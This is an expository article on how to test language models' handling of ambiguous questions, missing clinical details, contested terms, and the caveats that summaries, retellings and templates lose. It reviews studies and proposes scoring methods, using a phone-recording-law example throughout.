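*AmbigQA* (Min, Michael and colleagues, 2020) is the best-known source of questions with several readings. It takes 14,042 questions from an existing benchmark and finds that more than half are ambiguous. Models must find every plausible answer and rewrite the question to fit each one. A tester can use the rewritten questions to check whether a model could have answered each reading separately.

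A test set should cover different kinds of ambiguity. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) lists six: an unspecified time ("Who was the president?"), a name that several people share, several versions of one work, an unclear scope ("Where did fighting happen in WWI?"), wording with more than one meaning, and an unspecified region, as in the phone question.

Some ambiguity is also harder to notice. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) separates visibly incomplete questions, such as "Who won?", from those that look complete to anyone who doesn't know the subject. A model can respond to "Who won?" with a general request for more detail. The phone question looks complete, and a good clarifying question would use knowledge of the law to ask where both callers are. A test set of mostly visibly incomplete questions would make models look better at handling ambiguity than they are.

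At least two people should independently list the legitimate readings of each question and compare their lists, because one person can miss a reading. Someone who has only lived in Virginia, for example, may not think of Nevada. A reading is legitimate if a reasonable person could have meant it, so the lists should leave out remote possibilities. The annotators should record their disagreements, because a question that only one of them finds ambiguous is a weak test item. Saparina and Lapata (2025) point out in *Reasoning about Intent for Ambiguous Requests* that differing answers from several annotators are often the easiest evidence of ambiguity to get.

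The set also needs unambiguous questions as controls. Without them, a model that asks for clarification every time would get a perfect score. The simplest control is the same question with the missing detail supplied, such as "Can I record a call if we're both in Virginia and I'm on the call?" Some controls should have many good answers but only one reading, such as a request to name a desert animal, because having many answers is no reason to ask what the user meant.

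### Scoring the answers

For each answer, the tester records whether it names the reading it uses, whether it covers the other readings, and whether it asks the user to choose. Here is how some possible replies to the phone question would score:

| Reply | Names its reading | Covers the others | Asks |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes, if one party consents." | No | No | No |
| "Probably, but recording laws are complicated." | No | No | No |
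| "Under US federal law, yes, if one party consents." | Yes | No | No |
| "In most US states one person's consent is enough. Some need everyone's, and so does Germany." | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Where are you and the other person?" | No | No | Yes |

The second reply contains a hedge, so it would pass a test that counts hedges, but it fails all three checks because the user still can't tell what the answer depends on.

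The tester needs a strict rule for what counts as asking. *AM-Bench* (2026), a test of AI agents on incomplete tasks, counts only an explicit request to the user for information or permission that the task requires. Expressing uncertainty without making a request doesn't count, nor does an optional follow-up unrelated to the task. A reply can both answer and ask, so the tester should record the two separately.

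Saparina and Lapata use three measures for answers that cover several readings. *Recall* is the share of the listed answers that the reply includes. *Full coverage* is the share of questions for which the reply includes all of them. *Precision* is the share of the reply's answers that match one on the list. Suppose the list for the phone question has three rules: one-party consent, all-party consent and the German offence. A reply that gives only the first two has a recall of 2/3 and a precision of 1, but it doesn't count toward full coverage. If the reply to the Virginia control explains Nevada's rule as well as Virginia's, its precision is 1/2.

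Evaluations should report how often a model asks for clarification on ambiguous questions separately from how often it asks on controls. *CLEAT* (2026), which introduces a method for training agents to ask useful questions, reports how often an agent asks when an instruction is vague and how often it correctly decides whether to ask across vague and complete instructions. Its agent asked for clarification on 85.6% of the vague instructions and made the right decision on 83.95% of all instructions. Other methods with similar rates of asking differed substantially in how often they decided correctly. If half the instructions in a set are ambiguous, a model that always asks and one that never asks would both be right 50% of the time.

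A clarifying question that looks sensible may still get no useful information. *Clarify-Then-Search* (2026) tested this on 518 incomplete search requests, using a simulated user who could reveal only details from a hidden description of what they wanted. In about two thirds of cases, one clarifying question produced nothing usable. Questions about the user's city or province did especially badly, and the simulated user couldn't answer 75% to 87% of them. Part of that failure comes from the simulation, since a real person usually knows where they are. For the phone question, the model should ask about location. The tester should therefore judge a clarifying question by whether the possible replies would change the answer.

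The test should use the model's full answer in plain prose, because a summary can leave out an interpretation and a JSON field may have room for only one.

### What the tests have found

Early work found that models were poor at telling apart the meanings of ambiguous language. Liu, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *We're Afraid Language Models Aren't Modeling Ambiguity*, built AmbiEnt, a set of 1,645 linguist-annotated examples that identifies ambiguity by its effect on whether one sentence follows from another. Crowdworkers judged only 32% of GPT-4's disambiguations correct, compared with 90% of those in the dataset. *Asking Clarification Questions to Handle Ambiguity in Open-Domain QA* (2023) provided 5,653 ambiguous questions, each with a clarifying question, and divided the task into detecting the ambiguity, asking about it and answering after the user's reply.

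Su and Cardie compared how often models detect ambiguity with how often they act on it. They tested ten models that are now old, including GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, on 1,000 AmbigQA items, 575 of them ambiguous. When asked whether a question was ambiguous, most models identified 60% to 80% of the ambiguous ones. When asked the question itself, even the models most likely to seek clarification did so for only about 5% of the ambiguous items. Giving the models relevant Wikipedia passages made clarifying questions even rarer.

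This gap is large, but it probably overstates how often the models recognized ambiguity and ignored it. Most models also called many clear questions ambiguous, so some of their correct verdicts came from a general tendency to say "ambiguous". In addition, the behavioural test recorded only answers, refusals and clarifying questions, so a response that named Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one would have counted as a plain answer, although it keeps both readings open.

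The accuracy figures are another reason to separate ambiguity from missing knowledge. The Wikipedia passages raised average accuracy from 54% to 67% on the clear questions, but only from 46% to 55% on the ambiguous ones. Su and Cardie suggest that uncertainty about what the user meant limits accuracy on the ambiguous questions, and that more text can't resolve it.

Newer models vary widely in how often they ask questions. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right* (2026) reports 300 sessions in which agents worked on underspecified office tasks. GPT-5.2 asked at least one question in 52% of its sessions, Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 23% and Gemini 3 Flash in none. GPT-5.2 succeeded in only 3% of its sessions, compared with 11% for Claude, so asking more often didn't mean better results. However, the two models differ in many other ways, and these were long tasks rather than single questions.

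The setting also affects how often the same model asks questions. In *LHAW* (2026), Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked an average of 0.99 questions per task when the missing detail was critical and the simulated user was a supervisor. It asked 0.22 when the detail was harmless and the user was an executive. A tester who changes the user's description between runs may therefore mistake its effect for a difference between models. Models also seem to ask too few questions as conversations get longer. *AgentAbstain* (2026) summarizes an earlier test, ClarifyMT-Bench, in which ten models all asked too few questions and the problem grew as the dialogue went on.

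Covering several readings in one answer involves a trade-off. Saparina and Lapata trained Qwen3 4B, a small open model, to list each reading with its answer, rewarding recall on ambiguous questions and precision on clear ones. They compared it with models that were only prompted to do so and with a copy trained to imitate reference answers. They used Abg-CoQA, which contains questions about a passage of text, and Ambrosia, which contains requests to turn into database queries.

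| Model and method | Abg-CoQA: full coverage, ambiguous | Abg-CoQA: precision, clear | Ambrosia: full coverage, ambiguous | Ambrosia: precision, clear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 4B, prompt only | 45.5% | 40.6% | 3.8% | 18.8% |
| Qwen3 235B with reasoning, prompt only | 50.4% | 47.2% | 12.2% | 35.9% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained on reference answers | 20.3% | 70.6% | 58.8% | 74.7% |
| Qwen3 4B, trained with the two rewards | 61.0% | 40.7% | 74.1% | 74.7% |

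On Abg-CoQA, the model with the highest coverage also gave many unnecessary answers. Well over half of its answers to clear questions matched no reference answer. Saparina and Lapata consider unnecessary answers preferable to silently choosing one reading when safety is at stake, but such answers would be tiresome in everyday use. On Ambrosia, the same training improved coverage without reducing precision compared with imitation. A program can check database queries exactly, which may have made the reward more reliable.

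### Missing clinical information

A doctor's question may lack a detail that would change the answer, just as the phone question lacks a location. To test how models respond to incomplete clinical information, Tahermazandarani, Mahmood and colleagues (2026), in *When Confidence Fails*, gave five models 500 multiple-choice questions from MedMCQA, a set drawn from Indian medical entrance examinations.

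In one experiment, researchers added warnings of increasing strength, such as a note that some clinical details might be incomplete. Accuracy and stated confidence hardly changed. GPT-4o got 78% right with 91% confidence without a warning, and 80% right with 90% confidence under the strongest one. GPT-5 was slightly underconfident throughout. Mistral-7B was about 50% accurate and always at least 97% confident.

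According to the abstract, accuracy fell as uncertainty increased, but the results don't show this. The researchers also left all the clinical details in place, so the warnings gave the models little reason to become less confident. The experiment shows overconfidence in four of the models, but not a failure to notice missing information.

The other experiment replaced the correct option with "Insufficient information to determine the correct answer". GPT-4o chose this option 38% of the time and GPT-5 only 19%. However, fewer than a quarter of GPT-5's wrong answers had high stated confidence, compared with more than two thirds of GPT-4o's.

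These low abstention rates are hard to interpret because removing the right option takes away no information about the patient. A model that works out the correct diagnosis and finds it missing from the list could reasonably reject "insufficient information" as false.

In *Evaluating medical AI under missing information*, Afrasyab (2026) worded the replacement option "None of the other answers is correct" and told the models that such an option might apply. On 200 MedMCQA questions, four newer models failed to choose it 25% to 41% of the time. The models that Tahermazandarani and colleagues tested failed to choose the replacement option in that study 62% to 84% of the time. Newer models and a more helpful prompt may explain part of this difference, but the option's wording probably matters too.

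In another test, which did remove information, Afrasyab deleted the second half of the user's last message in 50 medical conversations and checked whether the model acknowledged the gap, qualified its answer or asked a question. GPT-5.5 judged the answers, and the share that were confident despite the gap ranged from 6% for Claude Opus 4.8 to 28% for Gemini 3.5 Flash.

The results depended on the choice of judge. GPT-5.5 rated 14% of its own answers overconfident, while judges from three other companies put the figure at 30%. On a sample of 50 answers, the four model judges approved 66% to 84%. Two independent clinicians approved 52% and 70%, and they agreed on only 74% of the answers. A tester who uses a model as the judge should therefore choose one from another developer and have at least two people mark a sample.

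Automatic deletion also produced some poor test items. Afrasyab examined 33 of the shortened prompts and considered 14 still answerable. Seven were rewriting or administrative tasks, where caution about missing clinical details makes little sense. When he counted only clinical questions that had lost relevant information, Claude Opus 4.8 was overconfident in 7% of cases, GPT-5.5 and Grok 4.3 in 21%, and Gemini 3.5 Flash in 32%. He made these selections himself and the sample is small, so the exact figures are uncertain. It would be safer to delete one chosen detail, have two people confirm that its absence changes the answer, and keep the complete version as a control.

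### Contested terms

Annotators can list the places a caller might be in, but they can't settle what counts as "hate speech" or a "qualified" candidate. Gur-Arieh and colleagues focus mainly on terms like these. They define ambiguity collapse as a model choosing one meaning for a term that has several legitimate ones, bypassing the ways people usually debate and justify meanings. A court that defines a disputed word has to give reasons, and a party can appeal, but a chat assistant's definition usually comes with no such procedure.

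They describe possible harms at three levels:

- Process: people lose the chance to work out a meaning for themselves. When a student asked a Khan Academy chatbot about the green light in *The Great Gatsby*, it gave one settled interpretation of a symbol that readers are meant to puzzle over.
- Output: the answer hides alternatives or the values behind a choice. A manager who asks for the most "qualified" applicant may get one name, with no sign that the model favoured productivity over leadership or teamwork.
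- Ecosystem: one interpretation spreads and becomes the default. If researchers use a model to label posts as "toxic", its idea of toxicity becomes part of the dataset and of later studies that treat the labels as fact.

These examples make the harms plausible, but the paper is conceptual and doesn't measure how common they are.

The argument affects how a tester should interpret agreement between models. Gur-Arieh and colleagues discuss a study in which He and colleagues had several models apply the written principles that Anthropic uses in training. The models disagreed in 85% of scenarios about what would benefit humanity. He and colleagues treat this as inconsistency and suggest stricter rules. Gur-Arieh and colleagues see it as a sign that the principle has several defensible meanings. They would worry more if all the models agreed, because that would hide the choice between those meanings.

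One way to test how a model handles contested terms is to compare the spread of its judgments with the spread of human ones. *Can Reasoning Help Large Language Models Capture Human Annotator Disagreement?* (2025) treats the share p of annotators who apply a label as the quantity a model should predict. The variance, p(1 − p), is highest when people split evenly. One score is the correlation between human and model variance across items, which shows whether the model is least certain where people disagree most. Another compares the shares themselves. Both are necessary because variance doesn't show which way the majority leans. If 60% of people call a post hateful and the model predicts 40%, the variance is 0.24 in both cases.

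The evidence on how well models reflect human disagreement is mixed. In *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* (2026), 13 models disagreed with one another much more about texts that divided human annotators. Disagreement between models can therefore help a tester find contested cases. But this doesn't show that any one model reflects the range of human opinion, and a user usually asks only one. *LLMs Capture Emotion Labels, Not Emotion Uncertainty* (2026) cites research by Ni and colleagues in which models were generally poor at predicting human disagreement.

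### When choosing one reading is reasonable

Gur-Arieh and colleagues accept that models often have to choose a reading. A model that never did would be exhausting to use, and every clarifying question takes some of the user's time. Whether a question is worth asking depends on how many people need a different answer and how much a mistake would harm them.

In the invented phone example, the flat answer is wrong for 39 of every 100 askers. Suppose the model asks for the location and is then right 95% of the time for the larger group and 90% for the smaller one. It would then be wrong for 7 of every 100, so asking would prevent 32 errors, or about one for every three people asked. If only 2% of askers were in the smaller group, the model would have to ask about 60 people to prevent one error. That might still be worthwhile when an error could lead to a criminal charge, but not when the question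 is about who voiced a cartoon character.

Clarifying questions can also lead people to check the answer that follows less carefully. In *Is That Clear?*, Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had 180 people use an assistant for everyday decisions such as choosing a smart lock or planning a trip. Half first answered two clarifying questions about their preferences. Two of the three responses each person received broke a requirement stated in the task. People who had answered questions were more satisfied, but they spent an average of 55 seconds reviewing a response, compared with 81 seconds for the others. They accepted 52% of the faulty responses unchanged, while the others accepted 39%.

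People who had answered questions also accepted more of the correct responses, 76% against 61% in the other group. The questions therefore seem to have made people more willing to accept any response, without clearly making them worse at telling good ones from bad. Some of the extra acceptance may have been reasonable, because the assistant used their replies to match their preferences, while the other group got preferences chosen at random. More worryingly, people who had answered questions accepted 60% of responses with an error in a part of the task the questions had covered, and 43% of those with an error elsewhere. Asking a caller which state they are in could similarly make them less likely to check what the assistant then says about that state's law.

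A model can often avoid the extra turn by stating which reading it assumes: "If you're both in a state where one person's consent is enough, yes." This adds a few words, and a reader in Nevada can see that the answer may not apply. If there are only a few readings, the model can answer each one. Saparina and Lapata set a limit of five readings and suggest that a clarifying question may be better when there are more. The fifty states would exceed that limit, but grouping them by consent rule would leave fewer readings. A fair test should accept any of these approaches and fail an answer only if readers can't tell which reading it uses.

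## Testing whether summaries and retellings keep the caveats

To show that a model summarizes badly, a test has to find that it dropped more caveats than a careful person would at the same length, or that it kept a claim and dropped the caveat that limited it. A missing caveat alone isn't enough, because any summary drops something.

### Counting what survives

The tester first marks every hedge, condition, population and attribution in the source text, and links each one to the claim it limits. An attribution names the person or study behind a claim. Two people should do the marking independently, as they should when listing the readings of a question. The model then condenses the text several times, using the same prompt as the system under test. Each marked qualifier has one of three outcomes:

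- The claim and its qualifier both survive, perhaps in other words.
- Both disappear.
- The claim survives without its qualifier.

The third outcome makes a claim sound broader or more certain than it was in the source. Two figures keep it separate from ordinary shortening:

survival rate = qualifiers kept / qualifiers in the source

stripping rate = claims kept without their qualifier / claims kept

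Suppose a source has ten claims with one qualifier each. One summary keeps four claims, three with their qualifiers. Another keeps six, also three with their qualifiers. Both have a survival rate of 30%, but the stripping rate is 25% for the first and 50% for the second.

Losing a claim is usually harmless, but not if the claim was an exception to something the summary keeps. For example, "Nevada requires everyone's consent for phone calls" limits "one person's consent is enough in most states", so the tester should mark it as a qualifier of that sentence. The tester should also note new claims and any hedges that have become stronger or weaker, because a count of surviving qualifiers would miss both.

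For comparison, people should summarize the same texts within the same word limit, because a longer summary has room for more caveats. If people keep half the qualifiers in 50 words and the model keeps a third, only the difference counts against the model.

### Broader claims in scientific summaries

Peters and Chin-Yee (2025), in *Generalization bias in large language model summarization of scientific research*, compared 4,900 model-written summaries with their sources. The sources were 200 abstracts from eight leading journals, half of them medical, and 100 full medical articles. Six of the ten models were in wide use in March 2025, and the other four were older.

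The researchers didn't count individual caveats. They recorded whether a text's conclusions included at least one of three kinds of broad statement:

- a generic, which describes a whole category without saying how many of its members it covers, such as "parental warmth is protective"
- a finding in the present tense, which reaches beyond the sample studied
- a recommendation to act

A summary was coded as an overgeneralization if it contained such a statement and its source did not, regardless of whether the broader claim might be true.

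One abstract concluded that two weekly doses of the drug dulaglutide controlled blood sugar better than a placebo over 26 weeks in young people with type 2 diabetes, without affecting their body mass index. Llama 3.3 summarized this by calling dulaglutide an effective and safe treatment option for such patients. It left out the doses, the placebo and the 26 weeks, and added a claim of safety that wasn't in the original conclusion.

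The table shows the share of summaries of the 100 medical abstracts that had a broad conclusion. The abstracts themselves had a broad conclusion 20% of the time. The "step by step" prompt was an instruction to work through the task systematically, and the accuracy prompt was an instruction not to introduce inaccuracies.

| Model | Simple prompt | "Step by step" | Accuracy prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
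| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 34% | 37% | 46% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 50% | 50% | 56% |
| Llama 2 70B | 51% | – | – |
| Claude 2 | 19% | – | – |
| ChatGPT-4o | 65% | 75% | 80% |
| ChatGPT-4.5 | 41% | – | – |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 89% | 76% | 93% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 31% | 39% | 24% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 40% | – | – |
| DeepSeek | 46% | 68% | 87% |

Only the 80 abstracts with narrow conclusions could become broader. With the simple prompt, Llama 3.3 broadened 71 of them, ChatGPT-4o broadened 48, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet broadened 14. Each of the six newer models narrowed a broad conclusion in only two to five summaries.

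Peters and Chin-Yee report that six of the ten models produced broad conclusions significantly more often than the abstracts did. One of the six, ChatGPT-4.5, misses the stricter threshold they set to allow for multiple comparisons, so the evidence is firm for the other five. They also conclude that newer models tended to do worse, which is clear for ChatGPT-4o and Llama 3.3 but not for ChatGPT-4.5. No Claude model differed significantly from the abstracts, although the share of broad conclusions rose from 19% for Claude 2 to 40% for Claude 3.7 Sonnet.

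The measure depends heavily on verb tense. One abstract said that drinking caffeinated coffee "did not" lead to more premature heartbeats than avoiding it, and the summary said that coffee "does not" increase them. This counts as overgeneralization, as the dulaglutide summary does, but is much less likely to mislead a doctor. For the four older models, the number of overgeneralized summaries equals the number that changed from past to present tense under every prompt. Some overlap is inevitable because generics are in the present tense by definition. But the headline rates don't show how often a summary dropped a dose, a population or a time limit, so a tester interested in those omissions has to count them separately.

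Even a generic claim that closely matches its source can mislead. Peters, Bertazzoli and colleagues (2025) point out in *Generics in science communication* that scientists also use generics, such as "statins reduce cardiovascular events", and that these can prompt overgeneralization when different audiences interpret them differently.

### Asking for accuracy, and comparing with experts

Asking for accuracy made the summaries more likely to contain broad conclusions, with odds 1.9 times as high as with the simple prompt. The share of summaries with broad conclusions rose from 46% to 87% for DeepSeek but fell from 31% to 24% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Peters and Chin-Yee suggest a parallel with people who are told not to think of something and then think of it more, but they didn't test this explanation. They also tried only one wording, so the result doesn't show that every accuracy instruction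 makes summaries worse, but it is a good reason to test one before relying on it. Lowering the temperature from 0.7 to 0, the least random setting, reduced the odds of a broad conclusion by 76%.

The researchers compared the models' summaries of the 100 full articles with those in *NEJM Journal Watch*, where medical experts summarize new studies for other doctors. The experts' summaries didn't differ significantly from the articles in how often they had broad conclusions. The odds of a broad conclusion were 4.85 times as high for the models' summaries as for the experts'. Odds ratios exaggerate differences between common events, so the usual description of this result, "nearly five times more likely", can mislead. If half of the experts' summaries had a broad conclusion, an odds ratio of 4.85 would mean that 83% of the models' summaries did.

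The odds ratio was about 29 for DeepSeek and 17 for ChatGPT-4o. For GPT-4 Turbo, accessed directly rather than through ChatGPT, it was about 2, which missed the study's threshold for significance. The analysis didn't adjust for length, and longer summaries have more chances to be classed as broad because one broad sentence is enough. The experts were writing for their peers, and summaries from a university press office might have been a less demanding comparison.

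### Research reports by newer models

Developers have since replaced the models in that study. *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents* (Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett, 2026) provides the closest evidence on recent ones. Its systems searched for documents and wrote reports with citations instead of summarizing a single text, so it isn't a replication. A claim is "smoothed" if the cited documents support part of it but the whole is stronger or broader than they justify.

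To detect smoothing, the researchers extract a report's main conclusions and run two model-based agents over everything the report cites. One looks for supporting evidence and the other for limits and counterevidence. A model then compares each claim with the evidence and scores it from 1 (no smoothing) to 5. A score of 3 or more means that the smoothing is material, and 4 or more that it is severe. These are the results for ResearcherBench, the largest of the four sets of questions:

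| System | Claims with material smoothing | Severe smoothing only |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol with web search | 27% | 2% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna with web search | 29% | 3% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 with web search | 52% | 4% |
| QUEST (open research agent) | 55% | 12% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 with web search | 60% | 6% |
| DR Tulu (open research agent) | 61% | 7% |
| Gemini Deep Research | 93% | 35% |

Current models therefore still have this problem. The rates depend on how strictly the scoring model judges and on an agent assigned to find objections, so the ranking is more informative than the percentages. In this test the Claude models smoothed more than the GPT models. The order was reversed in the earlier study, which is a reason not to assume that one company's models are always more careful.

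Singha Roy and colleagues attribute part of the smoothing to systems that don't read what they cite. GPT-5.6 Luna opened only 19% of the pages it cited, yet it was one of the two systems with the least smoothing. Unread sources therefore can't explain the differences between systems, even if each system would smooth less by reading more.

### When the source is only an abstract

A model that can't read a paywalled paper may have only the abstract, which is already a summary. *Will AI be overconfident about academic research findings when reliant on abstracts?* (Thelwall, 2026) examined whether abstracts state findings more strongly than the papers they come from. Thelwall gave articles from eight journals to GPT-OSS 120B, an open model from OpenAI. The model identified each article's main result and rated, from 1 to 10, how strongly the abstract, discussion and conclusion each claimed it.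 About 14,100 articles had all three ratings.

In six of the journals, covering subjects such as healthcare, chemistry and electronics, claims were weakest in the discussion and strongest in the abstract or the conclusion. In the humanities and social science journals, claims were about equally strong in all three sections.

This supports the idea that a model that sees only abstracts will overstate findings, but doesn't test that idea, because Thelwall didn't ask the model to summarize anything. All the journals came from one publisher, MDPI, and all the ratings came from one model. Thelwall argues that human ratings are unnecessary because the question is how a language model interprets the text. That is reasonable, but another model might interpret the text differently.

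If users will take a summary as an account of the whole paper, the tester should mark the caveats to be counted in the full text, not just the abstract. A summary can keep every caveat in the abstract and still lack those that appear only in the discussion.

### A hundred retellings

Programs increasingly pass text to one another, so a reader may see a summary of a summary. Ghafouri and Ferrara (2026), in *Lost Before Translation*, studied this with a version of the telephone game. They gave Gemini 3.0 Flash a text and told it to share the important parts with the next AI agent. A fresh copy of the model then received only that message and the same instruction, and so on for 100 steps. They ran 100 chains for each text. At the end of each chain, the model rewrote the last message for a human reader.

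The first text was an invented 195-word news article about a city's plan to renovate three libraries. The researchers marked 26 details in it. On average, 8.8 remained after 100 steps, and most of the loss came in the first 20. The half-life in the table is the number of steps it took to lose half of the details of that kind.

| Kind of detail | Left after 100 steps | Half-life in steps |
|---|---|---|
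| Name of the city | 100% | Over 100 |
| Name of the organization | 50% | Over 100 |
| Dates | 35% | 7–57 |
| Vote count | 30% | 7–57 |
| Percentages, quotations, durations | Under 25% | 1–3 |
| Hedges and people's claims | Under 25% | 1 |

Rewriting the last message for a human reader restored almost nothing. The half-life of one step for hedges is based on only two phrases in one article, and one of them, that the mayor "acknowledged concerns", is more of a concession than a hedge. Running 100 chains gives a precise average for those two phrases but no evidence about other hedges.

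A retold version of the article shows what a simple count of hedges can miss. In the original, a councilman who had voted against the plan said that the budget was likely to increase, and mentioned an earlier parks project that had gone 40% over budget. The retold version listed "potential budget overruns of up to 40%" among the project's risks. It kept a hedge, "potential", but presented an opponent's argument as fact and turned the earlier project's overrun into a forecast for this one. It also said that work would start in January 2024, although the original gave no year.

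### Convergence on moderate certainty

The second experiment used ten texts about artificial sweeteners and weight, each 55 to 60 words long. They ranged from very hedged ("speculative") to extremely assertive ("mathematical fact"). Their initial certainty scores ranged from 2.4 to 7.2 on a scale from 0 to 10. After 100 steps, all ten were close to 4.4. The four most hedged texts gained between 0.5 and 1.8 points, and the five most assertive lost between 1.3 and 2.6.

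Retelling therefore makes confident and tentative texts sound alike, which is a loss of discrimination in the wording. It doesn't always make a text sound surer. If one sweetener claim rests on a large trial and another on a few observations, a reader who sees only the retold versions can't tell which has the stronger evidence.

### Viewpoints turned into frameworks

Another text described three views on how organizations should handle personal data and presented them as perspectives people hold. After 100 steps, an average of 0.91 of the three views remained. The share of texts acknowledging that every option has costs fell from 100% to 59%. The original had no numbered lists or bullet points, but the final texts had an average of 1.13. Ghafouri and Ferrara describe this as a change from "some argue X, others believe Y" to a framework with pillars or dimensions.

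The 0.91 figure may overstate the loss. A program counted a viewpoint as present only if it found at least two keywords for it, so it could miss a paraphrase. The retold version that the researchers later showed to readers was a numbered list of three trade-offs. It touched on the benefits of data, its risks and public trust, but didn't indicate that people hold different views on them.

When a text contained four competing arguments, the more persuasive ones survived better. In debates about housing and campus speakers, an average of 25% of the key terms from strong arguments survived, compared with 14% from weak ones. Arguments for and against the proposals survived about equally well. When the researchers sent each argument through a chain alone, strength made little difference. A valid but less striking argument therefore seems most likely to be lost when the summarizer has to choose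 among several.

These experiments can't show why the caveats and viewpoints disappeared. The library article shrank from 195 words to about 50, so the model may have dropped hedges for lack of space. The instruction to share "the important parts" also implied that the model could leave things out. In the privacy text, viewpoints disappeared as the model introduced lists, but the lists may not have caused the loss. Testing this would require comparing versions of equal length in different layouts. All the chains also used one model, and chains run with another might settle at a different level of certainty.

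### How readers responded

Ghafouri and Ferrara then showed people either the original texts or versions that had gone through 100 steps and the final rewrite. About 200 people took part for each kind of text. The ratings are on a scale from 1 to 7, except for the factual questions.

| Text | Measure | Original | Retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| Library article | Factual questions answered correctly, out of 4 | 3.24 | 1.69 |
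| Library article | Has enough information | 3.49 | 2.86 |
| Hedged sweetener text | Credible | 3.78 | 4.42 |
| Hedged sweetener text | Confidence is appropriate | 3.72 | 4.74 |
| Assertive sweetener text | Credible | 3.42 | 4.31 |
| Assertive sweetener text | Confidence is appropriate | 3.65 | 4.41 |
| Privacy text | Presents several perspectives fairly | 5.90 | 4.85 |
| Campus speaker text | Presents both sides fairly | 6.46 | 4.46 |

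The paper's table gives 3.49 for recall of the original article, apparently by mistake. Its text gives 3.24, which matches the reported 81% of answers correct.

Recall fell mostly because the retold version left out information, not because readers forgot it. Two of the four questions were about the number of new jobs and the councilman who doubted the timeline, and the retold version mentioned neither. Only 1% of its readers named the councilman. The question as printed offered three names and no "not stated" option, and the mayor's was the only one of those names in the retold version. Many readers may therefore have attributed an opponent's criticism to her.

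People trusted the retold texts more than the originals. This looks like the most worrying result, but the originals were extreme. One called the link between sweeteners and weight "merely hypothetical", and the other called weight loss an "irrefutable fact". The retold version of the second was a single modest sentence saying that people use sweeteners to reduce calories and manage their weight, and readers had good reason to trust it more.

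The hedged text is a better example of harm. The original said that preferences "might simply shift elsewhere". The retold version said that people typically make up for the saved calories by eating more later in the day, and attributed this to "recent research". Readers found the retold version more credible, although its claim was stronger and the retelling had added the source. Because both the content and the certainty changed, the experiment can't show which raised the ratings. A carefully hedged text, such as a good scientist would write, might also have lost credibility in retelling, but the researchers didn't show readers one.

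Readers noticed when a retelling lost its balance. Those who saw the retold text about a campus speaker rated it two points less fair and were less confident in their own opinion (4.61 against 5.31), though their support for hosting the speaker hardly changed. People can apparently tell that a text has left out arguments, at least when it has shrunk to two sentences about a "four-pillar framework". The library readers likewise felt less well informed. A missing hedge may be harder to notice, because a short, fluent sentence shows no sign that it once had one.

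### What to expect from one to five retellings

Few texts go through 100 retellings, but most of the measured loss came early. A half-life of one step means about half of the hedges were gone after the first retelling. If each further step halved what was left, 25% would remain after two steps, 12.5% after three and 3% after five. These figures are probably too low for the later steps, because the overall loss slowed and the texts settled into a stable form. The first step, a single summary, matters most for ordinary use.

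Names, places and sums of money should stay largely intact through a few retellings, but the text would lose many of its hedges and sources. The preserved details could then make it look more reliable than it is.

Less is known about the other effects over short chains. The researchers scored certainty only at every tenth step, so the convergence on 4.4 could have taken anywhere from one to ten steps. Viewpoints disappeared quickly in the first 20 steps, while framework language built up gradually over the whole chain. A short chain may therefore lose viewpoints well before the remaining text becomes a framework.

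A tester can run a small experiment to find out whether retelling removes qualifiers only because it shortens the text. The model retells many texts that each contain several qualifiers, and the tester counts how many remain after one, two, three and five retellings. The model also condenses each original once, directly to the length of its fifth retelling. If both versions have lost the same number of qualifiers, the loss comes from shortening. If the fifth retelling has lost more, repetition also removes some.

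## Testing what a template does to an answer

Programs often shorten an answer and put it into a template in the same step, so a test of summaries can't show which change removed a caveat. Critics of templates say that the layout itself removes the conditions on each point and the links between points, even when there is room for them, because a bureaucratic form has places for points but none for "it depends".

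Some templates make a conditional answer impossible. If a program accepts only "yes" or "no" in a field called "legal", no model can use that field to say that the answer depends on where the callers are. A bullet can hold a whole sentence with its conditions, so a tester has to measure whether models tend to leave those conditions out.

### The phone answer in two layouts

Here is an invented answer to the phone question in prose:

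> Under US federal law, you can record a call you are taking part in, unless you are doing it to commit a crime or a tort. Some states, such as Nevada, require everyone's consent. Courts disagree about which state's law applies to a call between states, so if either of you is in a stricter state, it is safer to get everyone's consent. In Germany, recording the other person without permission is a crime.

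The same answer might look like this in a "Key points" box:

> **Key points**
> - Federal law: one-party consent
> - Some states: all-party consent
> - Calls between states: courts disagree
> - Germany: criminal offence
> - Recommended: get everyone's consent

The box leaves out the exception for crimes and torts, and it lists "Germany: criminal offence" without identifying the offence. It also drops the word "so", which in the prose presented getting everyone's consent as a way to deal with the disagreement between courts when one caller is in a stricter state. Without that link, the advice looks like general good manners. A check for missing topics would find nothing wrong, because every topic is still there.

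Some of this loss comes from shortening the answer from 72 words of prose to 20 words of bullets. Putting a bullet in front of each of the four original sentences would have lost nothing.

A template can also require the condition:

| Where the people on the call are | May you record? | Exception or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Both in Virginia | Yes, if you are taking part | Not if the purpose is a crime or a tort |
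| Both in Nevada | Only with everyone's consent | State law is stricter than federal law |
| One in Virginia, one in Maryland | Get everyone's consent to be safe | Courts disagree about which state's law applies |
| Germany | Only with the other person's permission | Recording without it is a crime |

The first column requires the writer to name a place for every rule, and a reader has to find the right row before reading the answer. The criticism is therefore more about what a template has room for than about tables or bullets in general.

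### A precedent at NASA

The space shuttle Columbia broke up on its return to Earth in February 2003, killing its crew of seven. A piece of insulating foam had struck its wing during launch. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Report Volume I* (2003) criticized, among many other things, a Boeing PowerPoint slide about the possible damage. Tufte, a well-known writer on the display of information, calls the passage, on page 191, "astonishing" in the post *Columbia Accident Investigation Board* (2003).

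The Columbia Accident Investigation Board also described a wider pattern in which people abbreviate and simplify information as it moves up a hierarchy, until it is "rolled-up" and weak signals drop out of memos and formal presentations. After foam hit a booster on an earlier shuttle flight, managers restated old assessments of foam loss at the review before the next launch. They didn't discuss the strike at the review before Columbia's last flight.

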